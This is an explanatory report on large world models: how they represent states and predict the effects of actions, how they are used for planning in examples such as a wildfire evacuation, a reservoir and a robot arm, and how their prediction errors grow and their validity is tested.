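# Large world models and their influence on human decisions

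## What a large world model is

A world model is a computer system that has learned from data to represent the state of an environment and predict how actions would change it. The environment can be a kitchen table, a city's road network, a computer program or a group of people. A large world model is one trained on broad data and intended for many environments and tasks. Researchers in robotics, computer vision, social simulation and reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) all use the term for systems they build, but they disagree about what it covers.

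*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), illustrates the idea with an imagined wildfire moving towards a densely populated suburb at 2 a.m. The incident commander needs to know which evacuation routes are still passable, which hospitals are within reach and where the power grid will probably fail next. Existing tools forecast these things separately, and conditions change faster than analysts can follow. A world model could combine the forecasts in one continuously updated picture, and the commander could test an evacuation plan on it before giving the order. Suppose the commander wants to know only what will happen over the next two hours if the police close the canyon road.

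### The basic vocabulary

Most of the terms come from a diagram of an agent and its environment that reinforcement learning textbooks have used for decades. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li goes through it in plain words in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). The *state* is the complete condition of the environment at one moment: where the fire front is, how dry the brush is, how many cars are on each road. Nobody sees the state directly. What reaches the commander are *observations*, such as camera pictures, emergency calls and readings from a wind gauge. An *action* is something that an agent does to the environment, here the closing of the road. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next. Since the same action in the same state can turn out in several ways, a world model describes the transition with probabilities:

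P(next state | state, action)

The expression means "the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action". For the action "close the canyon road", the model might assign a 70 percent probability to flowing traffic in the valley at 2:30 and 30 percent to a jam. It will assign different probabilities for "leave it open", and the commander wants to know the difference between the two forecasts.

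The true state is hidden, so the system has to estimate it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the standard Bayesian procedure. The system assigns a probability to every possible state, uses the transition rule to project those probabilities forward in time, and then reweights each state by how well it explains the newest observation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the canyon road is passable at 2 a.m. with probability 0.9, a passable road has an 80 percent chance of staying passable for half an hour, and a blocked road stays blocked. The probability that the road is passable at 2:30 is then 0.72. If a camera now shows thick smoke, which is three times as likely over a blocked road as over a passable one, the weights become 0.72 × 1 for "passable" and 0.28 × 3 for "blocked", and the probability that the road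 is passable falls to about 0.46.

A *rollout* is a chain of predictions in which each predicted state is the input for the next. Two hours in half-hour steps take four transitions. If s₀ is the starting state and a₁ to a₄ are the planned actions, the probability of one particular future is a product:

P(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ | s₀, a₁, …, a₄) = P(s₁ | s₀, a₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₃) × P(s₄ | s₃, a₄)

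An action on the environment is also called an *intervention*, to distinguish it from an event that someone only observes. The distinction matters when a model learns from records. Police tend to close a road when fire is already near it, so in records of past fires, closures occur alongside smoke, panic and jams. A system that had learned only what occurs together would predict a jam after every closure, including closures that would have prevented one. The Shanghai team therefore requires a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, as well as how observations vary together.

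A *counterfactual* is what would have happened under an action that nobody took. If the commander closes the road at 2:10, no one will observe that night's evacuation with the road open. Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual reasoning a central goal of world models. They use the phrase somewhat more loosely, to mean predicting the consequences of any action under consideration, including actions that were not in the model's training.

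*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives roads a 70 percent chance of staying open, about 70 in 100 of them do. One night of forecasts is not enough to check this. Calibration alone also doesn't make a model useful. If fire blocks one road in five on average, a model that gives every road a 20 percent chance of being blocked is well calibrated, but it gives the commander no information specific to the canyon.

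### Language models, hand-coded simulators and forecasts

In Stanford HAI's interview *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), Li makes the usual distinction that a language model predicts the next word, while a world model predicts physical consequences, such as what happens if someone reroutes traffic around a collapsed bridge. A language model can answer the commander's question, but only by continuing the text plausibly, based on what people have written about fires and roads.

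Some researchers think this contrast is too sharp. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that training a large language model amounts to learning a world model, because a system can compress so much text only by learning the principles behind it. The best-known evidence for this view comes from 2023, when researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network and identified the parts that stored the colour of individual pieces. By altering those parts, they could change the board position the model worked from. Mint contrasts this evidence with Li's reply that language models are "wordsmiths in the dark", able to describe a world they have no grounding in.

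The Othello result is evidence that training on sequences of symbols can produce a representation of state. More evidence is needed before applying it to the commander's problem, because a list of Othello moves fully determines the board, while no body of text determines the position of every car in a burning suburb. But the result does rule out a definition that excludes language models simply because they are language models. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works that has not yet been peer reviewed, notes that people who build language agents already use "world model" for simulation in text, including of websites and social settings.

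A conventional simulator also predicts the results of actions, but engineers write its rules by hand and place every object in advance. According to Zhang and colleagues, this technology is mature (factory and city models run on platforms such as Nvidia's Omniverse), but each new environment takes slow, specialist work. A world model learns its rules from video, sensor recordings and records of actions and their outcomes, so its users can set up new environments faster and update them as conditions change. One drawback is that a learned model usually has no equations for its rules that an engineer can look up, whereas a hand-coded fire model has one for how flames climb a slope.

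A one-off forecast such as "The fire will reach the ridge by 4 a.m." has the form P(next state | state). It leaves out the action, so the commander cannot use it to predict the effect of a decision about the road. Weather models are harder to classify. GraphCast, a learned weather model, does rollouts, repeatedly moving hundreds of atmospheric variables forward in time to produce a forecast. The Shanghai team classify it as a scientific simulator and not an "agentic" world model, because it neither selects interventions nor connects its predictions to action. Chu and colleagues hold that a weather emulator can be a world model without a planner attached. These positions are compatible, because a system can predict the results of actions without choosing them. Chu and colleagues do require that changing the model's input actions or premises changes the predicted future in a stable and sensible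 way.

### Where the idea and the name come from

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. An engineer does this when thinking through whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it. In the 1960s AI researchers gave machines such models, but for decades these systems worked only in narrow environments with explicit rules.

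Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990. He proposed using recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, to predict future states from observations, and training agents on those predictions. Around the same time, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea in a 2018 paper, with agents that learned to drive a virtual car and play a video game with the help of simulations their own networks generated.

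The word "large" came later, by analogy with large language models, and two groups attached it to quite different things in 2024. Liu and colleagues gave the name Large World Model, or LWM, to a model that processed long videos together with text. In September of that year Li and three co-founders launched World Labs, and PYMNTS's *World Labs Raises $230 Million to Build Spatially Intelligent AI* quotes the company's plan for large world models that "perceive, generate and interact with the 3D world". The company's website carried the phrase too, as an excerpt in Brain Networks Laboratory's *World Labs by Feifei Li* (2024) shows. It has since dropped out: World Labs' *About Us* page now has "world models" and "frontier models". (The company agreed in September 2026 to join the chipmaker AMD, World Labs (2026) announced.)

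There is no agreed number of parameters or amount of data above which a world model counts as large. For physical environments, the term still describes a goal more than an existing product. Commercial systems can generate narrow interactive 3D scenes, but Zhang and colleagues consider it an open research problem to build a general-purpose model that supports reliable planning across diverse real-world settings.

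### Renderers, simulators and planners

Li complains in the World Labs essay that the term "world model" is used for a video generator that produces impossible flames, a language model that improvises a game and a physics engine that simulates combustion correctly. She sorts these systems by their output.

A renderer produces observations, usually images or video for people to look at. It could show the canyon road under smoke in convincing detail but contain no information about whether fire would reach it. A simulator produces states, which describe geometry, physics and dynamics in a form that a person or a program can use for calculations. A planner takes an observation and a goal and produces an action. Renderers are the most commercially mature and planners the least. Li concedes that almost all the impressive robot demonstrations of the last two years took place in constrained laboratories,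 with few objects and short tasks. She considers simulators the most consequential because a faithful simulation can produce both pictures and the effects of actions. That ranking also suits her company, whose product Marble generates 3D environments with surfaces that a physics engine can use.

The Shanghai team call Li's categories the most influential recent attempt to clarify the term, but object that they classify outputs without saying what the underlying model is. A single internal model can produce pixels, states or actions, depending on the query. Their example is Nvidia's Cosmos 3, a single network that renders in one mode, simulates in another and proposes actions in a third, so it fits all of Li's categories. They add a second axis for how a system represents the world, whether as raw observations, compressed internal states or explicit 3D structure, and describe the two schemes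 as complementary. Li had already made part of this point in her essay, where she calls the categories three projections of a single underlying understanding. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to ask first what a system outputs or what the model behind the outputs is.

*Reduced-Order Models* (2026) points out that Li's categories also leave out whether a model can detect when it is wrong. This omission seems the more serious one for someone about to act on a prediction. Her scheme classes a fire model as a simulator whether it reports when tonight's wind is unlike anything in its training data or answers with the same confidence every time.

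### The definition from here on

The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition of a world model. It recommends separating predictive world models, which forecast future states conditioned on actions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic sensory data that need not be controllable. Because this report is about decisions, it uses "world model" in the predictive sense, to mean a learned system that represents the state of an environment and predicts how it changes in response to actions.

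By this definition, a video generator that ignores actions is not a world model, however realistic its output. A weather model that makes predictions but has no input for actions is a borderline case. A language model counts when someone uses it to predict what an action would lead to. "Planner" is used here more narrowly than in Li, to mean the part of a system that compares the predicted results of several actions and picks one. The planner uses the world model but is separate from it.

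A *social world model* is a world model whose environment is people, groups or institutions. Chu and colleagues explain that success with physical environments is weak evidence about social ones, because researchers can often check a physical prediction against known equations, whereas people's beliefs about a social situation change it. The Shanghai team would not call an unrestricted model of a whole nation a social world model.

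### From data to a changed world

The canyon road example shows how a world model affects what people do. The model learned its transitions from recordings of earlier fires and evacuations, and it estimates the present state from tonight's observations. It then predicts what could happen next, using at least one set of rollouts for closing the road and another for leaving it open.

Someone then has to decide what counts as better in order to compare the options. Suppose the rollouts give a 2 percent chance that fire traps 200 people if the road stays open, and a 20 percent chance that a jam traps 30 people if the police close it. The expected number of people trapped is 4 with the road open and 6 with it closed, so a commander who wants to minimise that number will leave it open, while one who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome will close it. The model's probabilities don't determine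 which rule to use.

The commander may then follow the comparison, overrule it or ask for an option that nobody has tried. (In a self-driving car, the planner acts directly, without this human choice.) The police close the road, drivers turn towards the valley, and new observations come in from a suburb that the decision has already changed. If the record of that night is later added to the training data, it will show the evacuation with the road closed, but not what would have happened with the road open.

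## How a learned model predicts the result of an action

A system that plans with a world model works in five steps. An *encoder* turns the observations into a state, and the world model predicts the next state for a possible action. The system repeats the prediction until the rollout is long enough, scores each predicted future and chooses an action. A reservoir is simple enough to work through all five steps with arithmetic.

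### Planning on a reservoir

Suppose a reservoir holds at most 100 units of water, and its operator has a gauge at the dam, flow sensors upstream and a rain radar. From these readings the encoder produces a state of two numbers: a level of 80 and an expected inflow of 15 units a day. The operator can release 0, 10 or 20 units a day, and the transition rule is

level tomorrow = level today + inflow − release

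Applying the rule twice gives a two-day rollout for each plan. The planner scores each plan by how far it ends from the target of 85 units.

| Daily release | Level after day 1 | Level after day 2 | Distance from 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 110 | 25 |
| 10 | 85 | 90 | 5 |
| 20 | 75 | 70 | 15 |

The planner therefore releases 10. With the same predictions but a target of 75, to leave room for a storm, it would release 20.

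The level of 110 is impossible because the reservoir would overflow at 100, but the rule above doesn't account for the spillway. A learned model has the same gap if its training records include no days when the reservoir was full.

Most planners carry out only the first action of a plan, then observe the result and plan again, a method engineers call *model predictive control*. Suppose 25 units flow in on the first day instead of 15. The level is then 95, and the three plans now lead to 125, 105 and 85, so the planner switches to a release of 20. Replanning corrects for the bad forecast, but it can't recover water already released.

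The number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. If a planner can choose one of three release amounts each day, there are 9 plans for two days and 4,782,969 for two weeks. For long plans or continuous actions, planners try a sample of the possibilities.

A learned world model gets its transition rule from training rather than from a programmer. The main designs differ in what the model is trained to predict.

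### Predicting the next frame

A generative world model produces the next observation itself, such as the next video frame. Many of these models work with *tokens*, small units into which a program has divided a text or compressed a video. For a model that predicts one token at a time, training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(next token | earlier tokens, actions)

The loss is low when the model assigned a high probability to what came next in the recording. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes two versions of Nvidia's Cosmos, a family of video models for robots and vehicles. One predicts tokens in order, as above, and the other is a diffusion model, which learns to recover a clean recording from a copy with added noise. Nvidia trains both on general video before adapting them to particular uses. A Cosmos model without an input for actions can continue a video,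 but it becomes a world model in the predictive sense only after further training on video paired with actions.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 takes a text description and generates an environment that a user can move through. According to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), the model produces 24 frames a second, each based on the description, the preceding frames and the user's latest action. A one-minute rollout therefore has 1,440 transitions. Small errors accumulate, and the environment stays consistent for only a few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) explains that Genie 3 can be trained without recordings of which button someone pressed at each moment, because it infers actions from unlabelled video by sorting the changes between frames into categories and treating these as its actions.

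Genie 3 contains no planner. When DeepMind tested its SIMA agent in the generated environments, SIMA pursued a goal by sending movement commands, and Genie 3, which was not given the goal, generated the resulting frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list limits that matter for real decisions. Agents can perform only a narrow range of actions, simulating interactions between several independent agents remains a research problem, and the model can't reproduce real places with geographic accuracy.

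### Predicting an abstract representation

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that predicting every pixel wastes a model's capacity. A model can predict the path of a thrown ball but not the exact position of each blade of grass behind it, and a generative objective penalises errors in both. His alternative, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), predicts a list of numbers that represents the missing part of a scene.

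Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid blocks of each clip and minimised

loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with parts hidden and y is the complete clip. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ marks the hidden places. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that this loss doesn't adjust directly. Without that precaution, training could reach a perfect score by giving every clip the same uninformative representation.

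The resulting model had no input for actions, so Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a second predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each action consists of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The videos included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or its success. One part of the training loss measured the error in predictions made from real frames. Another part measured the error when the model predicted two steps ahead using its own first prediction as input, which was meant to reduce the build-up of errors in rollouts. Chu and colleagues call a model a "simulator" rather than a "predictor" only if it can chain its steps into a future that still obeys the rules of the environment.

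The two objectives preserve different information. A generative model has to keep whatever it needs to redraw the scene, including texture and lighting. Its output takes a lot of computation to produce, but people can look at it. A joint-embedding model can drop details that don't help its predictions, but people can't interpret its output until someone connects it to a task. Tran cites early benchmarks in which JEPA models needed 1.5 to 6 times less training data for comparable results, though this advantage may or may not hold at larger scale.

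*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment. It is hard to know in advance which aspects a decision will need. Ripples on the reservoir don't affect how much water to release, but muddy seepage below the dam might be the first sign that it is failing. A planner can't use a detail that the encoder has discarded. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Shanghai team agree with LeCun that exact pixels shouldn't be the goal, but they still value reconstruction as a check because a poor reconstruction shows what the compressed state has lost.

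### The same steps on a robot arm

A person gives V-JEPA 2-AC a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph and the current camera picture into representations. The planner then draws 800 possible movements at random, predicts the representation each would lead to, and scores each movement by the distance between that representation and the photograph's. It keeps the best movements, draws new ones close to them and repeats this ten times. The robot arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes another picture, and the search starts again.

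In one reaching test, the correct movement was about 10 centimetres, but a movement of about 5 centimetres got the model's best score. The system replanned after every movement, so despite errors like this, the arm ended within 4 centimetres of its goal in the reaching tests.

Assran and colleagues tested the model in two laboratories that were not in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to copy demonstrated movements, which produces actions directly from images without predicting their results.

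| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The V-JEPA 2 paper also describes a test in one of the laboratories that used a Cosmos model adapted to take actions as input. With this model, the robot reached the target position in 80 percent of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Planning each movement took 4 minutes with Cosmos, even with only 80 candidates per round, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC.

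The tests used real arms and real objects, so the results are stronger evidence than a video of a generated scene. But the tests were small and were run by the model's own developers. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task, and eight successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, so the model didn't have to do the long-range part of the planning. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked well.

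### Language models as models of text environments

A language model can also predict the result of an action when the environment consists of text. The model reads a record of an agent's actions and their results, then predicts the next piece of text, which is the next state. If the agent opens a drawer, for example, the model has to write what is inside. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five software environments. The agent does household tasks in ALFWorld, carries out laboratory experiments in SciWorld, and solves puzzles in a story in TextWorld. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and StableToolBench consists of calls to software tools.

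The researchers first gave commercial models three examples of how each environment responds. They then fine-tuned two small open models on recorded episodes, using 40,000 for each of the household, laboratory and puzzle environments and 70,000 for the shop. The table shows the percentage of next states that each model predicted exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
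|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 48.9 |

The two columns describe different models, so the difference between them doesn't show how much fine-tuning improved any one model. A model can also score higher on exact matching by learning an environment's stock phrases. GPT-5's score in ALFWorld rose from 35 percent with no examples to 67 percent with three, and it probably learned more from those examples about the expected wording than about how kitchens work. For a similar reason, *MemWM* (2026), a later study of text-based world models, treats exact matches and word overlap as insufficient measures. In the household and laboratory environments, Li and colleagues also gave the model a full description of the starting state, including things hidden from the agent.

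Their second test is closer to what a decision-maker needs. An agent completed tasks entirely inside the world model, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. With the fine-tuned Qwen model, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop. GPT-5, for instance, succeeded in 51 percent of shopping tasks when it used the shop directly, but in only 31 percent when its actions inside the model were replayed in the shop.

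The shop is harder because search results depend on its stock, which the model can't work out from the agent's actions. According to The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*, the ratio rose to nearly 1 when the researchers started the simulation from real observations. More training also helped. Accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 episodes in the household and laboratory environments, but was still improving at 70,000 in the shop. These results don't measure how well language models predict people.

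### Whether capable agents contain a world model anyway

Octo chose its movements without a separate world model, and most general-purpose assistants have no component with that name. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a world model, since an agent can keep observing the world directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model.

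The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent observes the complete state. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can require the agent to complete up to n sub-goals in order, or let the agent complete any one of several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ is a kind of failure rate.

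Someone who can observe only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a true probability of 0.8 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.60 if the agent can handle only two sub-goals, which makes the estimate useless. The maximum error falls to 0.19 with 11 sub-goals and 0.06 with 101.

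The proof uses goals that give the agent a choice between two outcomes. Suppose a sticky valve opens on 70 percent of attempts, and a robot must commit to either "it opens at most k times in 100" or "it opens more than k times in 100". A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high, and it will switch near 70. An observer who varies k can use the switching point to estimate the probability that the valve opens, without looking inside the robot.

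This argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal for the next step. They tested the method on agents with longer goals in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

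The error limit is less useful for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the limit is about 0.005, almost five times the probability, even for the agent with 101 sub-goals. An agent could therefore perform well by this standard and still have no useful estimate of how often a dam fails.

A chatbot that books travel or writes software doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. It observes only part of its environment, websites and people change, and nobody has compared it with the best possible agent on every goal of a given length. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) partly addresses this by extending the result to partly hidden states, randomness and less general agents. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves the agent's behaviour contains the information, but leaves open whether the agent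 uses it to plan.

The theorem is still a good reason to ask what an assistant can predict, whatever its developer calls it. An assistant that reliably completes long and varied tasks in an office's software probably contains a fairly accurate model of how that software responds. Similar reasoning suggests that an assistant equally reliable at negotiating would contain a social world model, but this inference is weaker because people don't behave according to fixed probabilities.

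### The newest systems

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes it as a real-time simulation with sound, more advanced physics, natural human motion and steering by Google's Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, the system uses Gemini Omni to ground appearance and behaviour in the real world, and other Gemini models help keep the simulation coherent. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before.

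The product combines a world model with something close to a planner. Smartmania's *Genie 4* describes how Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the generated frames, divides a goal into steps and checks whether each step has succeeded. In a robotics demonstration, another model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote captions for the steps of a task, and Genie 4 generated video of a humanoid robot playing draughts. Such a video doesn't require a real robot to move. A caption is also a much coarser action than the seven numbers that V-JEPA 2-AC receives, and it doesn't specify how far a motor should turn.

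The published evidence for Genie 4 consists mainly of demonstrations that Google selected, and the two news reports repeat the company's claims without measurements of their own. DeepMind acknowledges that details and objects can drift, especially in longer simulations. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objects that a model can show a ball rolling down a hill convincingly without having learned any physics. This is a fair objection to judging the model by its pictures, but it isn't a test of the model. Google began offering Genie 4 to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November, and gen-ai.news' *Genie 4 is now available* (2026) notes that the company had not yet published the technical improvements in full.

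Nvidia's latest release is easier for outsiders to examine than Genie 4. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported on 5 November that the company had put new Cosmos 3 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The models generate video that responds to actions, for work on robots and autonomous vehicles. Nvidia had also published the weights of an earlier Cosmos model, so Meta's researchers could connect it to their own robot arm, and they found that it never completed the pick-and-place task. Genie 4 subscribers can explore the worlds it generates, but they can't run that kind of experiment without access to the model.

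## How prediction errors grow and how validity is tested

A world model that predicts the next moment well can still be a poor guide to action. Small errors accumulate over a rollout, planners tend to pick the options that the model overrates, and a plan can lead into conditions that the training data didn't cover.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. In its example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. The model loses track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop. A model used for a decision needs *validity*, which means that it matches reality closely enough for that particular use. A model of a hospital wing can be valid for showing how the lobby will look but not for planning an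 evacuation.

### How errors accumulate over a rollout

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far a plan's predicted value can be from its true value. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Suppose each step of a plan earns a reward between 0 and R, and a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as one today. The discount γ is below 1, so a plan can be worth at most R/(1 − γ). Let ε be the model's largest one-step error in *total variation*, the share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states. If traffic will flow with probability 0.71 and the model predicts 0.70, the error is 0.01. As long as the model gets the rewards themselves right,

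|predicted value − true value| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice, once because a wrong state can affect all the rewards that follow it, and once because the model can make such a mistake at every step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved that this limit is looser than necessary. The usual proof adds ε at every step, so with ε = 0.01 it counts all the probability as misplaced after 100 steps and then keeps adding. In fact the predicted and true distributions still overlap by at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Their replacement is

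|predicted value − true value| ≤ R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

The table compares the limits for ε = 0.01 and R = 1.

| Discount γ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

Lobel and Parr's limit cannot be tightened further, because they constructed a case that reaches it exactly. Their case is equivalent to a pump that earns one unit each day it runs. Suppose the pump has a 1 percent chance each day of breaking for good, but the model predicts that it will never break. With γ = 0.99, the model values the pump at 100, while its true value is about 50. Yet the model's daily forecast for a working pump is right 99 percent of the time.

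Both formulas give an upper limit, and the actual error may be far smaller. For example, a thermostat brings a room back to its set temperature, so an early error in the predicted temperature shrinks over time. The formulas are also hard to apply to a real system, because ε is the largest error over all states and actions, while a test normally reports the average error over the cases someone happened to collect. The formulas apply to a social world model only if people's behaviour follows fixed probabilities.

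The limits above apply when someone uses the model to estimate the value of a single plan. Lobel and Parr show that if a planner instead uses the model to search for the best plan, its choice can fall short of the truly best plan by up to twice the limit. For γ = 0.99 that is 99.5 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. Frequent replanning helps when the model has the current state wrong, because each new observation corrects it, but it doesn't fix a wrong transition rule. For example, an engineer who checks the pump every morning will know whether it is running, but the model will still predict that it can't break.

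### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

Suppose a city uses a world model to compare ten designs for a flood barrier. Each design would prevent 100 million dollars of damage, but the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 million dollars. The highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the design with the highest estimate will appear, on average, to prevent about 131 million dollars of damage. Picking the highest estimate causes this overestimate even though the model is unbiased.

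Choosing among the ten designs does no harm here because they are equally good, but deciding whether to build one can. If a barrier costs 120 million, the city will build it and lose 20 million. Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse.

The more options a planner compares, the more it tends to overrate the one that looks best. With a hundred equally good options, the best-looking one is overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations of the prediction error. With 800, the number of movements that V-JEPA 2-AC's planner sampled in each round, the figure would be about 3.2. The real figure is smaller because errors for similar movements tend to be similar. The effect also shrinks when the options differ in quality by much more than the size of the errors.

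The search also favours options whose values the model predicts least accurately. Suppose a flood barrier is worth 100 million. If the design is familiar and the model's error has a standard deviation of 5 million, the model will almost never value it at 130 million or more. If the design is untried and the standard deviation is 40 million, this will happen more than one time in five. Wang and colleagues list several defences, including MOPO, a method that lowers a plan's score where the model's predictions are uncertain. This helps only if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Another remedy is to estimate the chosen option's value again with a model or data whose errors are unrelated to the first model's. For the flood barrier, this second estimate would be 100 million on average.

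### Conditions outside the training data

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second version of the simulation lemma, which replaces the model's largest error with its average error on the data it learned from. The average error is easier to measure, but the formula then needs another term for the difference between the plan being evaluated and the behaviour that produced the data. This term is a problem for anyone who wants to improve on past practice, because the more a new plan departs from what people did before, the less the data support the model's prediction about it.

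*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that physical systems keep changing and that the most important events, such as rare faults, may never appear in the training data. Zhang and colleagues use the term *simulation-to-reality gap* for cases in which a system performs well in simulation and then fails in the real world. They attribute these failures to sensor noise, lighting, weather, wear and unexpected human behaviour.

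Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, gave robots new instructions in a simulator. The model Octo moved the correct object in 47.9 percent of 288 familiar sub-tasks, but in 16 percent of 75 sub-tasks with new wording, such as placing a cube to the right of a plate. It put the object in the right place in 16 percent of the familiar sub-tasks and in none of the new ones. Another model, RT-1-X, moved the correct object more often under the new instructions (29.3 percent, up from 16.5), so new conditions don't always lower performance. Both models produce actions directly, so the results show how robots perform outside familiar conditions but are only indirect evidence about world models.

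### Realistic pictures and correct physics

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that generate realistic-looking videos also predict correctly. They filmed 66 physical experiments, such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck in the way. Filming each experiment twice from three angles produced 396 eight-second videos. A model received either the first three seconds or only the last frame of those three seconds, and had to generate the next five seconds. The benchmark, Physics-IQ, measures how closely the generated video matches the real recording in its pixels and in where, when and how much movement occurs. A score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the first recording as the second recording is.

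The best of eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos were the most realistic. To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked which one was generated. Gemini correctly identified 55.6 percent of Sora's videos, barely better than guessing, and 86.9 percent of those from one version of the model Lumiere.

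Across eight models, the correlation between realism and the physics score was −0.46 (p = 0.249). Motamed and colleagues describe the two as uncorrelated, but eight models are too few to establish this, since the result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.9 to 0.4. The result is still evidence against a strong positive correlation, and without one, realistic-looking videos are not a good reason to trust a model.

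Sora also scored low because its videos often cut to another camera angle against instructions. The benchmark penalises these cuts heavily, though they have little to do with physics. Other failures were plainly physical. In Runway Gen 3's video of a burning match going into a glass of water, a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it. Some videos were successful, such as VideoPoet's video of paint smearing on glass. The models only had to continue a recording, so the scores don't measure how well they predict the effect of an action that someone is considering. A poor picture also doesn't prove that a model is bad, because, as the Shanghai team point out, a model can capture the state a decision depends on and still render it poorly.

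Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the benchmark itself and found that 69 of its 198 test items had unclear prompts, some of them factually wrong. In 59 items, the reference recording contained movement unrelated to the physical effect. They corrected these faults, changed the scoring so that every item counts equally, and tested six newer models. The ranking changed considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between the old and new orders, where 1 would mean no change. The best model scored about 35 out of 100 on the revised version. The highest published score on the original version was by then 62.6, roughly double VideoPoet's 29.5, but a different model earned it under the old rules.

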